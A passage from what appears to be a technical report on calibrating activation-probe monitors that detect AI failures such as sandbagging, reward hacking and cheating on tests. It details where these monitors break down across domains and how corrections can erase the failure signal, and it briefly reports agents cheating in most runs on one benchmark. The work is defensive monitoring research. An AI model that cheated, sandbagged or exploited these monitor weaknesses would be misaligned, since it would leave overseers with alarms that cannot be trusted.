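The joint probe of Ying and colleagues is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it appears, because it was trained on every domain it was tested on. Suppose two unrelated signals lie in perpendicular directions, each with an AUROC of 0.99 in its own domain. With equal noise in all directions, a probe that adds them would still have an AUROC of 0.95 in both. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and that adding the separate probes together worked about as well.

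Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers a little more, while the general direction had the opposite effect. The transfer among their five kinds of statement is better evidence of a shared signal, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

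Testing on a domain left out of training is more informative, but the results conflict. Azizian and colleagues found large losses, whereas Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that training on several datasets helped considerably. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. When probes were trained on all the datasets except the one being tested, the average reached 0.73 to 0.91 for five instruction-tuned models but rose by at most 0.05 for three older GPT-2 models.

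The studies may conflict partly because their answers came from different sources. Cho and colleagues supplied the correct and incorrect answers, as Lee and colleagues did, whereas Azizian and colleagues used answers that the models had written. The pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that a direction found with supplied answers may not work on answers a model writes itself. A safety monitor reads a model's own output, so the less encouraging result, from Azizian and colleagues, is probably more relevant.

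How a dataset was built also seems to matter more than its subject. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a truth direction transferred across writing styles and medical specialties but lost 0.12 to 0.21 AUROC between collections of medical questions. Question format did not explain the larger loss. The word "domain" can therefore mislead, because two medical benchmarks may differ more in their activations than cardiology and dermatology do within one benchmark.

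In some cases, transfer still depends on the subject of the questions. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) trained probes on financial, medical and transport questions. Transfer between finance and medicine gave final-layer AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, while transfers involving transport gave 0.52 to 0.74. This pattern held in all six models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar grouping among probes for different types of deception, which fell into five clusters. In one cluster, the scores for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types correlated at 0.84 to 0.97.

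Probes also learn domain-specific cues that they don't need. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compared probes that read a model's hidden states with probes that read how widely its attention heads spread their attention. Outside the training domain, AUROC fell by 0.299 for the hidden-state probes and by 0.131 for the attention probes. An untrained average over the attention heads did as well as the transferred attention probes, so what training had added was useful only in the training domain.

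Overall, the evidence better supports signals shared by groups of related datasets than a single universal direction or a separate direction for every domain. Much of it concerns whether statements or answers are true, rather than whether a model is misbehaving. Reward-hacking signals may transfer better. Tsatsos cites Bergen and colleagues (2026), whose reward-hacking probes were trained on synthetic examples and transferred to evaluation environments outside their training data.

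### Telling an offset from a changed direction

With some labelled runs from the new domain, a developer can tell these problems apart by comparing three AUROCs: the old probe's in its training domain, the old probe's in the new domain, and that of a new probe trained in the new domain. The new probe should read the same layer and combine tokens in the same way, and the developer should test it on runs kept out of its training. If the old probe works well in its own domain, there are three main possibilities:

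- The old and new probes rank the new domain's runs about equally well. The old direction still works, so if its threshold fails, the likely cause is an offset or a change in spread, and adjusting the scores can help.
- The new probe ranks them much better. The old direction is wrong for this domain, and the developer needs to retrain the probe, train it on several domains or select a subspace.
- Both rank them poorly. The layer may contain no usable linear signal, or the labels may be too few or too unreliable to find it.

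All comparisons must stay within the new domain, because an offset alone can change a pooled AUROC. The ratio that Tsatsos uses puts the comparison on a more useful scale:

separation kept = Φ⁻¹(transferred AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(target-trained AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that scores for failing and benign runs are normally distributed with equal spread. The table applies it to the studies above and to the compliance probes of Sadhu and colleagues, whose thresholds failed badly in some new domains. The ratio is approximate where a study reports averages.

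| Study | New data | Transferred AUROC | Target-trained AUROC | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | Another compliance domain | 0.943 | 0.952 | 95% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.936 | 36% |
| Yoo and Skapars | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 24% |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Another knowledge domain | 0.563 | 0.783 | 20% |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting five cities instead of two | 0.57 | 0.82 | 19% |
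| Cho and colleagues | HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark | 0.18 to 0.47 | 0.99 | −39% to −3% |

Only the compliance probes are good candidates for a score correction, because most of the separation is missing in the other rows. The last row also shows why comparing AUROCs is safer than comparing directions. Cho and colleagues report a cosine with a magnitude of only 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions, which suggests near-chance transfer. But the lowest AUROC is well below chance, so on at least one model the old probe pointed partly in the wrong direction.

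A gap between the old and new probes doesn't prove that failure affects the activations differently in the new domain. Failure may have the same effect as before, while unrelated variation along the old probe's direction has grown, for instance because runs in the new domain cover more varied topics. Retraining can still help in that case, because the new probe can give less weight to the noisy directions.

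The target-trained probe is an imperfect standard too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. A target-trained probe can also score misleadingly well if it has learned a prompt template. The original probe would then seem as if its direction had stopped working, even if it detected the actual failure.

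Small samples also limit the comparison. With 20 failing and 200 benign test runs, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is small enough to detect a collapse like the one on sandbagging, but too large to detect the loss of a tenth of a probe's separation.

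## Estimating a domain's offset from benign runs or a few labels

When a probe still ranks runs well in a new domain, we only need to estimate the domain offset a_d without also subtracting part of the failure rate. The mean score of all the domain's runs depends on both, so the estimate has to come from data known to be free of failures. Genomics researchers solved a version of this problem by using measurements that the biology under study should not affect.

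### Control genes

A negative control gene is one that researchers assume in advance is unrelated to what they are studying. Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, give two examples: spike-ins, which are RNA molecules that the laboratory adds to its samples, and housekeeping genes, which cells use for basic upkeep. If the measured levels of these genes are high in one batch, the batch is the likely cause.

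The RUV methods (for "removing unwanted variation") build on this idea. The simplest, RUV2, has two steps:

1. Find the main patterns of variation across samples, using only the control genes.
2. Include those patterns as extra variables when estimating how the biological group affects every other gene.

RUV4 first removes the known group's effect from all the genes and finds patterns in what is left. It then uses the control genes to estimate how much those patterns overlap with the group. Both methods need each sample's group, which for a monitor would be the failure label.

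In *Correcting gene expression data …*, Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015) studied the harder case where the groups are unknown. Removing every pattern found in the control genes is risky there, because a pattern may coincide with the biology. One of their methods uses ridge regression, which penalises large corrections and so removes only part of each pattern. Another uses replicates, which are samples of the same tissue measured in two settings, so any difference between them must be unwanted variation or noise.

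They tested these methods on simulated data with 10,000 genes, of which 100 were true controls. The table gives the squared error left after correction, divided by the squared size of the true data. For the rows marked "poor controls", they used the other 9,900 genes as controls, even though the biology affected those genes.

| Correction | Biology unrelated to unwanted variation | Biology coincides with it |
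|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Remove control-gene patterns completely | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| The same, poor controls | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Remove them partly, by ridge regression | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| The same, poor controls | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 |

With poor controls, complete removal was worse than no correction. Ridge regression halved the error when biology and unwanted variation coincided, but probably without telling them apart. The two were equally strong in this simulation, so simply removing half of their sum would give an error of about 0.33. The replicates did separate them, because they shared the same biology but differed in the unwanted factors, which requires replicates in more than one batch. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* warns that a related method, RUVs, fails when batch and biology coincide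 perfectly, because it removes only variation that appears among replicates.

Controls can also vary with the property under study. *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins* describes yeast data in which the spike-in readings were correlated with growth rate. An RUV correction based on those readings removed much of the real effect, leaving only 44 RNA transcripts that differed between the slowest- and fastest-growing yeast.

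### Reference samples and control wells

A second approach is to measure the same reference sample in every batch. In the earlier example, healthy tissue reads 5 at laboratory A and tumours read 7, while laboratory B reads 3 units too high. If A handles only healthy tissue and B only tumours, but both also measure the same healthy reference, the reference reads 5 at A and 8 at B. Subtracting the reference leaves 0 for A's samples and 10 − 8 = 2 for B's tumours. This is the true difference, even though each laboratory's own samples are all of one tissue type. Geneticists call this the ratio method because the readings are logarithms, so subtracting the reference is the same as dividing by it on the original scale.

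The Quartet Project made reference materials for this purpose from the cells of a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. It stocked more than 1,000 vials of each material, according to *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials*. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one twin's material as the reference and tried to tell the other three family members apart across 15 batches. Every batch contained samples from all three in the balanced design, while in the confounded design each person's samples came from a different five batches.

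Subtracting batch means and running ComBat both grouped the samples perfectly in the balanced design, but did about as well as chance in the confounded one. The ratio method worked well in both. Even one reference measurement per batch helped, and Yu and colleagues recommend two or three, which adds about 3% to the cost of a batch of 96. The method also worked with fairly noisy references. This was a favourable test, because the reference and the study samples were the same type of cell from one family. The method assumes that the reference doesn't change from batch to batch.

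A monitor has no exact counterpart to this reference when the batches are domains, because no run can belong to both coding and medicine. When the batches are versions of the model, the same benign transcripts can serve as the reference. A developer can feed them to the old and new versions and subtract the change in mean score.

Control wells in cell imaging are a closer match for domains. Laboratories testing drugs on cells leave some wells with only the solvent, DMSO. The cells differ between laboratories, but none has received a drug, just as benign runs from different domains have different content but no failure. Li, Kirchoff and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles*, used these wells to align neural-network embeddings of cell images from several laboratories. Their correction, CORAL, is

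X̂ = X C_s^(−1/2) C_t^(1/2)

where X holds all the embeddings from one laboratory, C_s is the covariance matrix of its control wells, and C_t is that of the control wells at a reference laboratory. The first factor removes the laboratory's own pattern of spread and correlation, and the second imposes the reference pattern. Because the matrices come only from control wells, a laboratory that tested more potent drugs would not have their effects normalised away. Without this step, the embeddings mainly reflected which laboratory had made the images.

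CORAL would be hard to apply to a language model's activations. These embeddings had 128 coordinates, but an activation may have 4,000, and the covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer control runs than coordinates. CORAL also matches covariances, not means, so it would not remove a domain offset by itself. For a fixed linear probe, a developer can start with a much simpler method.

### How many benign runs are enough

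A simpler method is to average the scores of n benign runs from the domain and subtract that average from every score in the domain. The average includes only benign runs, so the domain's failure rate doesn't affect the correction. If benign scores have a standard deviation of σ, the estimated offset has a standard error of σ/√n.

The table shows how this error affects a monitor with Δ = 2, σ = 1 and a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign runs and 64% of failing ones. Each range covers estimates from one standard error too high to one standard error too low.

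| Benign runs | Standard error | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8–11.6% | 46–79% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 3.1–7.8% | 55–72% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4.1–6.1% | 60–68% |

Five benign runs give only a rough estimate of a domain's offset, but that is much better than no estimate. In the earlier example, an uncorrected offset of 1.5 caused false alarms on 44% of benign runs.

This method assumes that a domain's benign scores have the same shape and spread as those from other domains. A developer who doesn't trust that assumption could set the threshold at the highest score among the n benign runs, which gives an average false-positive rate of 1/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution. That rate is 17% with five runs and falls to 5% with 19.

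### Shrinking small samples towards other domains

A developer with many domains can reduce the error by pulling each estimate towards the average offset, as ComBat does for genes:

a* = (nτ²â + σ²ā) / (nτ² + σ²)

Here â is the domain's own estimate, ā is the average over all domains, and τ² is the variance of the true offsets. Sampling error makes the estimates vary more than the true offsets do, so the developer can estimate τ² by subtracting σ²/n from the variance of the estimates. If each domain's estimate uses five runs, σ²/n is 0.20, and the estimates have a variance of 0.45 across domains, then τ² is about 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25.

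Suppose ā = 0, σ = 1, and a new domain's five benign runs average 1.5. The shrunken offset is 1.25 × 1.5 / 2.25 = 0.83. If 20 runs had the same average, it would be 1.25. Over many domains, shrinkage lowers the typical error from 0.45 to 0.33 with five runs, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with 20.

Shrinkage brings this improvement but raises the false-positive rate in the domains that most need a correction. If a domain's true offset is 1.5, shrinking an estimate from five runs leaves about 0.67 of it uncorrected on average, and the false-positive rate averages 17%, compared with 7% without shrinkage. A developer who sees a large estimate from a handful of runs should collect more benign runs from that domain before relying on the shrunken value.

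### Failures among the trusted runs

If a share c of the trusted runs are in fact failures, their average score is

a_d + cΔ

and the correction subtracts cΔ too much. With Δ = 2 and c = 10%, the error is 0.2, which lowers recall from 64% to 56%. More runs don't help, because the error doesn't depend on n. Beyond about 25 runs, it exceeds the standard error.

Contamination will usually be worst in the domains where the model fails most. In the earlier example, 30% of runs failed in domain A and 2% in domain B. If reviewers remove 80% of the failures and keep every benign run, failures make up 7.9% of the trusted runs in A and 0.4% in B. The corrected benign levels then differ by 0.15, compared with 0.56 after subtracting each domain's whole mean. Imperfect review removes most of the error, but the remaining error is in the same direction.

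Using the median of the trusted runs instead of the mean gives some protection against failures among them, especially those with extreme scores. With 10% contamination, the error is 0.13 when Δ = 2 and never exceeds 0.14, however large Δ is. However, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's.

Developers should not use the monitor's own score to choose the trusted runs. In a domain with an offset of 1.5, keeping only runs that score below the old threshold of 1.645 would discard the highest 44% of benign scores and lower the estimated offset to about 0.8.

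### A monitor fitted only on successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a monitor that uses only trusted runs. It looks for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished without raising an error. At each step t, it compares the agent's activation h_t with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate over the steps of successful runs:

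z_t = |(h_t − μ)/σ| / √d

where d is the number of coordinates. The run's score is its highest z_t. Unlike a linear probe, this score rises when the activation moves away from normal in any direction, so a change of domain could raise it as easily as a failure could.

The main test used 660 airline and retail customer-service runs by Llama-3.1-8B, of which 64 succeeded. The monitor's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length alone and 0.716 for the number of steps.

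On a smaller dataset with 21 successful runs, shrinking the trusted set hardly changed the AUROC, which was 0.842 with all 21 runs, between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five, and 0.803 with three. These figures are probably too high, because the reference could include successful runs that the monitor then scored. In retail, which had only five successes, the AUROC was 0.715 when all five were in the reference but 0.473 when each was left out in turn. Five successes are too few to measure either figure well, but the gap is a reason to doubt that five trusted runs are enough for this kind of monitor.

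Contaminating the trusted set didn't seem to do harm either. When Naagarajan and Streif added failing runs until they made up 30% of the set, the AUROC went from 0.842 to 0.849, while that of a detector based on text embeddings fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Their explanation is that most steps of a failing run look normal, so failing runs barely change an average taken over steps, whereas the text detector represents each run by a single vector.

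However, AUROC measures only ranking, and contamination can also make the threshold too high. The monitor flags runs that score above the 90th percentile of trusted runs. If 30% of the trusted runs were failures and they all scored above the benign runs, the threshold would be higher than two-thirds of the failures' scores, and the monitor would miss two-thirds of similar failures.

Evidence on whether a reference transfers between domains is mixed. In the larger dataset, AUROC stayed close to its within-domain value when the reference came from the other domain. Even so, Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the reference does not transfer cleanly between domains or agents, and they recommend calibrating each deployment separately. Changing only the agent's sampling temperature lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.818 to 0.793, with the old reference. A new reference raised it to 0.814.

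Collecting trusted runs can also be difficult. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in only 6 of 105 airline runs, and Naagarajan and Streif estimate that matching the 64 successes of the main test would take roughly a thousand runs. On the BAITBENCH task where agents cheated in 82.5% of runs, finding 20 benign runs would mean checking about 114.

### Matched versions of the same task

Benign runs alone are enough to estimate the offset, but they can't show whether failure still adds Δ to the score. A developer can estimate both by creating a benign and a failing version of each task. The benign versions give the offset, and the average difference within pairs gives Δ, because anything the two versions share cancels out. With 20 pairs and σ = 1, the standard error of Δ is 0.32 if the versions share nothing, and 0.22 if the task accounts for half the variance in scores.

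To generate training data for their high-stakes probes, McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation in the same field, involving the same kinds of people. They then asked for a message from each situation, with the two messages as similar as possible. One pair had a teacher whose class discovers illegal dumping by a chemical plant and a teacher whose class is losing interest in composting.

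The two versions can differ in much more than the label. A classifier that saw only word counts separated high-stakes from low-stakes training messages with 88.9% accuracy. For an agent, a closer match would be two attempts at the same coding task, where the model rigs the tests in only one. But if the developer has to instruct the model to cheat, the attempts also differ in that instruction, and the estimate of Δ may be too large.

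### A few labels from the new domain

Labelled runs from ordinary use avoid this artificiality. McKenzie and colleagues first trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages, then continued training on small labelled samples from each of four new datasets. Training on 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 labelled examples.

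These AUROCs were computed within each dataset, so the extra training must have changed how the probes ranked messages. Unlike benign anchors, a few labels can therefore correct for a changed direction as well as an offset. The result doesn't show how well 32 labels would set a threshold. The original probes needed recalibrating because they mostly underestimated the stakes, by amounts that varied between datasets.

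In the simple score model, 16 benign and 16 failing runs give standard errors of 0.25 for the offset and 0.35 for Δ. But if only 2% of runs fail, finding 16 failures by random sampling takes about 800 labels, while finding 20 benign runs takes about 20. It therefore makes sense to start with benign runs and search for failures only if the developer suspects that the signal has changed.

### Label-shift estimators

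Several methods estimate a domain's failure rate from unlabelled scores, assuming that only the failure rate has changed. One is the iterative label-shift correction that did badly on language-model judges. Another is black-box shift estimation, which uses error rates measured on labelled data from the old domain. With two classes, it amounts to the earlier formula for estimating a failure rate from the share of runs flagged.

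An offset can make the estimated failure rate very inaccurate. In domain B, whose offset is 1.5, the raw monitor flags 45.3% of runs. With the old recall of 64% and false-positive rate of 5%, the formula gives a failure rate of 68%, but the true rate is 2%.

Subtracting the benign mean first corrects this, but only as accurately as the mean is estimated. The table shows the estimated failure rate when the offset from 20 benign runs is one standard error too high or too low. These estimates ignore sampling error in the share of runs flagged.

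| Domain | True failure rate | Offset too high | Offset too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| B | 2% | −1.5% | 6.9% |

So twenty benign runs per domain are enough to show that the model fails far more often in A than in B, a difference that per-domain normalisation hides. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate in B from a 5% one would take more runs.

Labels can work better even when the assumption holds exactly. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested models that assign probabilities to a list of options, such as the possible sentiments of a financial news item. The study resampled labelled test data to change only how often each class occurred. For the commercial model Jev, the iterative method reduced calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment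 and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no clear effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with labelled data from before the shift reduced the error much more.

### When the benign runs are too easy

The greatest weakness of a benign anchor is that the runs easiest to verify may not be typical. A developer might trust coding runs that passed a simple test, or conversations that a reviewer could clear quickly. If ordinary benign runs score 0.5 higher than these, a threshold meant to give 5% false positives will give 13%, and if they score 1 higher, it will give 26%.

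The gap between benign security requests and ordinary coding prompts in the Gemini study was about that large, so ordinary prompts would have been a poor anchor for security work. Common labelling practices can cause the same problem. McKenzie and colleagues discarded examples whose stakes GPT-4o judged ambiguous. This makes sense for training, but the remaining low-stakes examples are unusually clear, and an anchor drawn from them could be too low for the borderline conversations a deployed monitor also has to score.

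Relying on successful runs carries a similar risk, since agents tend to succeed on easier tasks. Naagarajan and Streif found that adjusting for transcript length lowered the monitor's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. Some of the monitor's original performance may have come from differences in length between successful and failing runs, although the adjustment may also have removed real signs of failure.

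The most direct check is to label a random sample of the domain's runs and compare the benign ones with the anchor. Detecting a gap of 0.5 reliably takes about 63 benign runs in each group, and a random sample that large would itself be a better anchor. Comparing the median score of all the domain's runs with the anchor's median needs no new labels. If no more than 5% of the domain's runs fail and benign scores are normally distributed with σ = 1, the median of all runs can exceed the benign median by at most 0.07. A gap much larger than that, after allowing for sampling error, means that the anchor is too easy or that the model fails more often than the developer thought. Either would justify labelling a random sample.

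## Tests for over-correction

After correcting a monitor's scores, a developer needs to check that the correction removed the domain offset and kept the failure signal. Testing whether the corrected score still predicts a run's domain is a poor check when failure rates differ between domains, because it favours corrections that also remove some of the failure signal.

### Why the domain should stay partly predictable

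A perfect monitor scores every failing run 1 and every benign run 0. It has no domain offset, but its scores still partly predict the domain when failure rates differ. In the earlier example, 30% of runs fail in domain A and 2% fail in domain B. If one run is drawn at random from each domain, the run from A scores higher 29.4% of the time, the run from B scores higher 1.4% of the time, and the rest are ties. With ties counted as half, the score predicts the domain with an AUROC of 0.64.

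He et al. give the general formula, ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference in failure rates. They prove that this is also the upper limit on the AUROC of any score that depends on the domain only through the failure label. An AUROC above 0.64 therefore shows that some other domain difference remains, but a lower value doesn't rule one out.

The next table gives the AUROC for predicting the domain from four versions of the score in the example, with Δ = 2 and σ = 1. An overall audit uses all runs, while a within-label audit compares benign runs only with benign runs and failing runs only with failing runs. Each AUROC uses whichever direction of the score predicts the domain better.

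| Score | All runs | Benign runs only | Failing runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Minus domain mean | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| z-score | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Minus benign mean | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Z-scoring passes the overall audit almost perfectly but fails both within-label audits. A should have higher scores overall because more of its runs fail, but z-scoring pushes A's scores too low and cancels out that difference. Subtracting the benign mean does worse in the overall audit only because it keeps the real difference in failure rates.

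He et al. found a similar case when they tried to hide the chest tube in their X-ray embeddings. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the embeddings passed two overall audits. In the first, a linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees this, so the result is no evidence about new images. In the second, the best predictor reached 0.804 on new images, which was below the limit. But among images with the same diagnosis, a predictor that was also given the diagnosis reached 0.771, well above the 0.578 that the researchers allowed for noise.

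The overall audit was also misleading about TC-LEACE, the variant that equalises means within each label. Its overall AUROC of 0.857 made it look worse than LEACE, although the two were almost equal within diagnoses. On the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the overall and within-label figures differed by 0.003 on average. The choice of audit therefore matters most when failure rates differ widely.

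The within-label audit of a monitor should use its final scores, not the activations. Activations from benign coding and medical runs will differ because their subjects differ, which is harmless unless it affects the score. The audit needs labels, though labeled benign runs alone will reveal an offset between domains. Its main weakness is that a monitor that gives every run the same score will pass, even though it is useless.

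### How genomics measures the trade-off

Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells, and researchers often want to combine data from many laboratories. Cell type corresponds to the failure label. Batches often contain cell types in different proportions, just as domains have different failure rates.

Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, used adversarial training to try to make batches indistinguishable. This training rewards a network for producing embeddings that a second network cannot assign to the right batch. As they strengthened the reward on pancreas cells from mice and humans, the network began to mix enzyme-producing cells with immune cells. At the strongest setting, it mixed in insulin-producing beta cells too. If one species has too few cells of some type, the network can hide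 the difference only by mixing that type with another.

Researchers therefore score the removal of batch effects and the preservation of biology separately. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner et al., 2021) tested 16 methods on 13 tasks with more than 1.2 million cells in total. It used 14 metrics, with batch removal making up 40% of the overall score and retained biology 60%. Scaling the gene-expression data before correction improved batch removal in 79% of comparisons but reduced retained biology in 72%, a trade-off that a single combined score could hide.

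The benchmark also shows that researchers have to decide what counts as a batch effect. In one task, the cells that line blood vessels came from two parts of the lung, where they have different functions. Some methods merged the two groups, but Scanorama kept them apart. Either result could be right, depending on whether the researcher wants a broad overview or the differences between locations. Developers of a safety monitor have less choice, because a difference in failure rate is always part of the signal.

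Individual metrics can be misleading too. *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data* (Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues, 2024) simulated three samples. One contained two cell types in equal parts, and each of the others contained a different one of those types. Mixing was measured with iLISI, which estimates the effective number of samples among a cell's nearest neighbours. With no batch effect, the score was about 1.75, because a cell's neighbours could come only from the two samples containing its type. Erasing the difference between cell types as well raised the score to about 2.75, so the data scored better after losing its biological signal.

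Their alternative, CiLISI, measures mixing separately within each cell type and gave both datasets similar scores. Methods no longer score higher for erasing biological differences, but they don't score lower either, so they also measure how well cell types separate. This second measure is essential because a method can get perfect mixing scores by mapping every cell to the same point, as *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying* (2025) points out.

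A method can score well on an over-correction metric by correcting too little. *scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* (2025) compared several methods, and Scanorama had the best over-correction score, 0.012, where 0 means minimal risk. But plots showed that cells of the same type were still separated, so Scanorama had probably corrected too little.

*Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) criticises another common family of metrics, silhouette scores, which compare a cell's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. When the groups are batches, each batch can get a top score by overlapping with one other batch, even if it remains far from all the rest. On an atlas of breast tissue, a silhouette metric for batch removal ranked the worst integration highest. Monitor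 developers could make the same mistake by comparing each domain only with the one most like it. Coding might match data analysis, and medicine might match biology, while a large offset remained between the two pairs.

### Batch predictability beside task accuracy

*RXRX1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) measured both how well the batch could be predicted and accuracy on a useful task. The dataset contains 125,510 microscope images of cells from 51 batches. The task was to identify which of 1,138 genetic treatments, if any, the cells had received.

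They compared a standard network with two corrections. Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training that discourages the network from encoding the batch. AdaBN normalises the network's internal features with each batch's statistics, much as per-domain normalisation does with scores. In the table, treatment accuracy is measured on batches not used in training, and batch accuracy is measured on new images from the training batches. Random guessing would identify the correct batch about 2% of the time.

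| Method | Treatment accuracy | Batch accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.1% | 59.2% |
| Gradient reversal | 71.2% | 1.8% |
| AdaBN | 87.1% | 16.4% |
| Both | 86.2% | 2.3% |

Gradient reversal made the batch hardest to predict but also had the lowest treatment accuracy, so a developer who selected for low batch accuracy would have chosen the worst method for the task. AdaBN raised treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, although it left the batch about eight times as predictable as chance.

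This is partly because gradient reversal did not hide the batch well in new batches, according to Sypetkowski and colleagues' plots. A domain audit should therefore include domains that the correction was not fitted on. AdaBN's success also depended on every batch receiving the same set of treatments, which meant that normalising by batch removed little of the difference between treatments. The result is good evidence for normalisation in a balanced design, but a monitor's domains are rarely balanced in this way.

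### Planting known failures

In *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested for over-correction by removing beta cells from four of five batches of human pancreas cells, then checking whether each method still kept the remaining beta cells apart from other types. Adding adversarial training to their own method raised its batch-mixing score from 0.12 to 0.34 but lowered its beta-cell separation score from 0.54 to 0.005. An overall measure of clustering still stayed above 0.92. The separation score is a silhouette score and has the weaknesses described above, but a plot also showed the beta cells moving towards another cell type.

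A developer can run a similar test on a monitor:

1. Take a set of benign runs from one domain.
2. Replace some of them with known failing runs, so that failures make up 2%, then 10%, then 30% of the set.
3. Repeat the whole correction each time, including any step that estimates a mean or selects trusted runs.
4. Compare the share of runs flagged with the share that the monitor's recall and false-positive rate predict.

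The next table gives results under the simple score model with a threshold of 1.645. The benign-anchor figures assume an accurate estimate of the benign mean.

| Planted failures | Flagged, benign anchor | Recall, benign anchor | Flagged, z-score | Recall, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | – | 5.0% | – |
| 2% | 6.2% | 64% | 5.1% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 64% | 6.1% | 45% |
| 30% | 22.7% | 64% | 6.2% | 20% |

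The flag rate rises as predicted with the benign anchor but barely moves with z-scoring, because the failures also raise the mean and spread used to compute the z-scores. If half the runs failed, z-scoring would flag only 4.6% of all runs, fewer than if none had failed.

Keeping the remaining benign runs the same at each level makes small changes easier to see. If 20 failures replace 20 of 1,000 benign runs, the benign anchor should produce about 12 more flags, give or take two or three, while z-scoring would produce only one more.

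Step 3 matters because z-scoring would pass the test if the developer kept the mean and standard deviation from before adding the failures. The test should follow the operator's procedure in deployment. Likewise, an anchor may perform worse if the trusted runs come from imperfect review. If reviewers miss a fifth of the failures, the flag rate at 30% failures is about 20% instead of 22.7%.

The test does not detect an offset that the correction has missed. In a domain with an offset of 1.5, the raw score's flag rate rises from 44% to 60% as failures go from 0% to 30%. That increase is nearly right, but a 44% false-positive rate is far too high, so the developer must also check the false-positive rate before adding any failures.

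Planted failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. If they come from another domain, or from a model instructed to misbehave, the monitor may catch them and still miss natural failures. The test would then show that the correction preserves a signal, but not whether that signal can be used to detect the failures that occur naturally.

### Random domain labels

A good correction method should leave data almost unchanged when there is nothing to correct. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Antonsson and Melsted, 2025) tested this by randomly dividing the cells of real datasets into two fake batches, applying eight correction methods, and measuring how much the results changed. The random division was repeated 25 times for each dataset.

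Many correction methods changed the data a great deal. In one blood dataset, 179 genes differed significantly between two types of immune cell before correction, and more than 800 did after correction with either MNN or Seurat, two popular methods. ComBat and Harmony altered the groups of similar cells least, but ComBat produced an unusual number of significant genes when the statistical model included the fake batch. Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony, which reduces its correction where the batches are already well mixed.

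A developer can test a monitor's correction by taking runs from one real domain, assigning them to fake domains at random, and applying the correction. Scores should change only by the error in estimating each fake domain's mean and spread. For benign runs corrected by mean subtraction, about 2% should move from one side to the other of a threshold set for 5% false positives if each fake domain has 20 runs, and about 0.4% if each has 500. Much larger changes suggest that the correction is fitting noise, a particular risk for methods that estimate a full covariance matrix.

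Uncorrected scores pass this test, and so do z-scored ones if there are enough runs. Z-scoring is safe when domains fail at about the same rate, and assigning runs to fake domains at random makes their failure rates similar.

If the runs have labels, the developer can make the test stricter by assigning runs so that 30% fail in one fake domain and 2% in the other. Both groups come from the same real domain, so there is no offset to remove and their average benign scores should stay equal. Subtracting each group's mean moves those averages 0.56 apart when Δ = 2. This gap measures the damage from unequal failure rates, using the domain's own failures.

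### Checking against labelled runs

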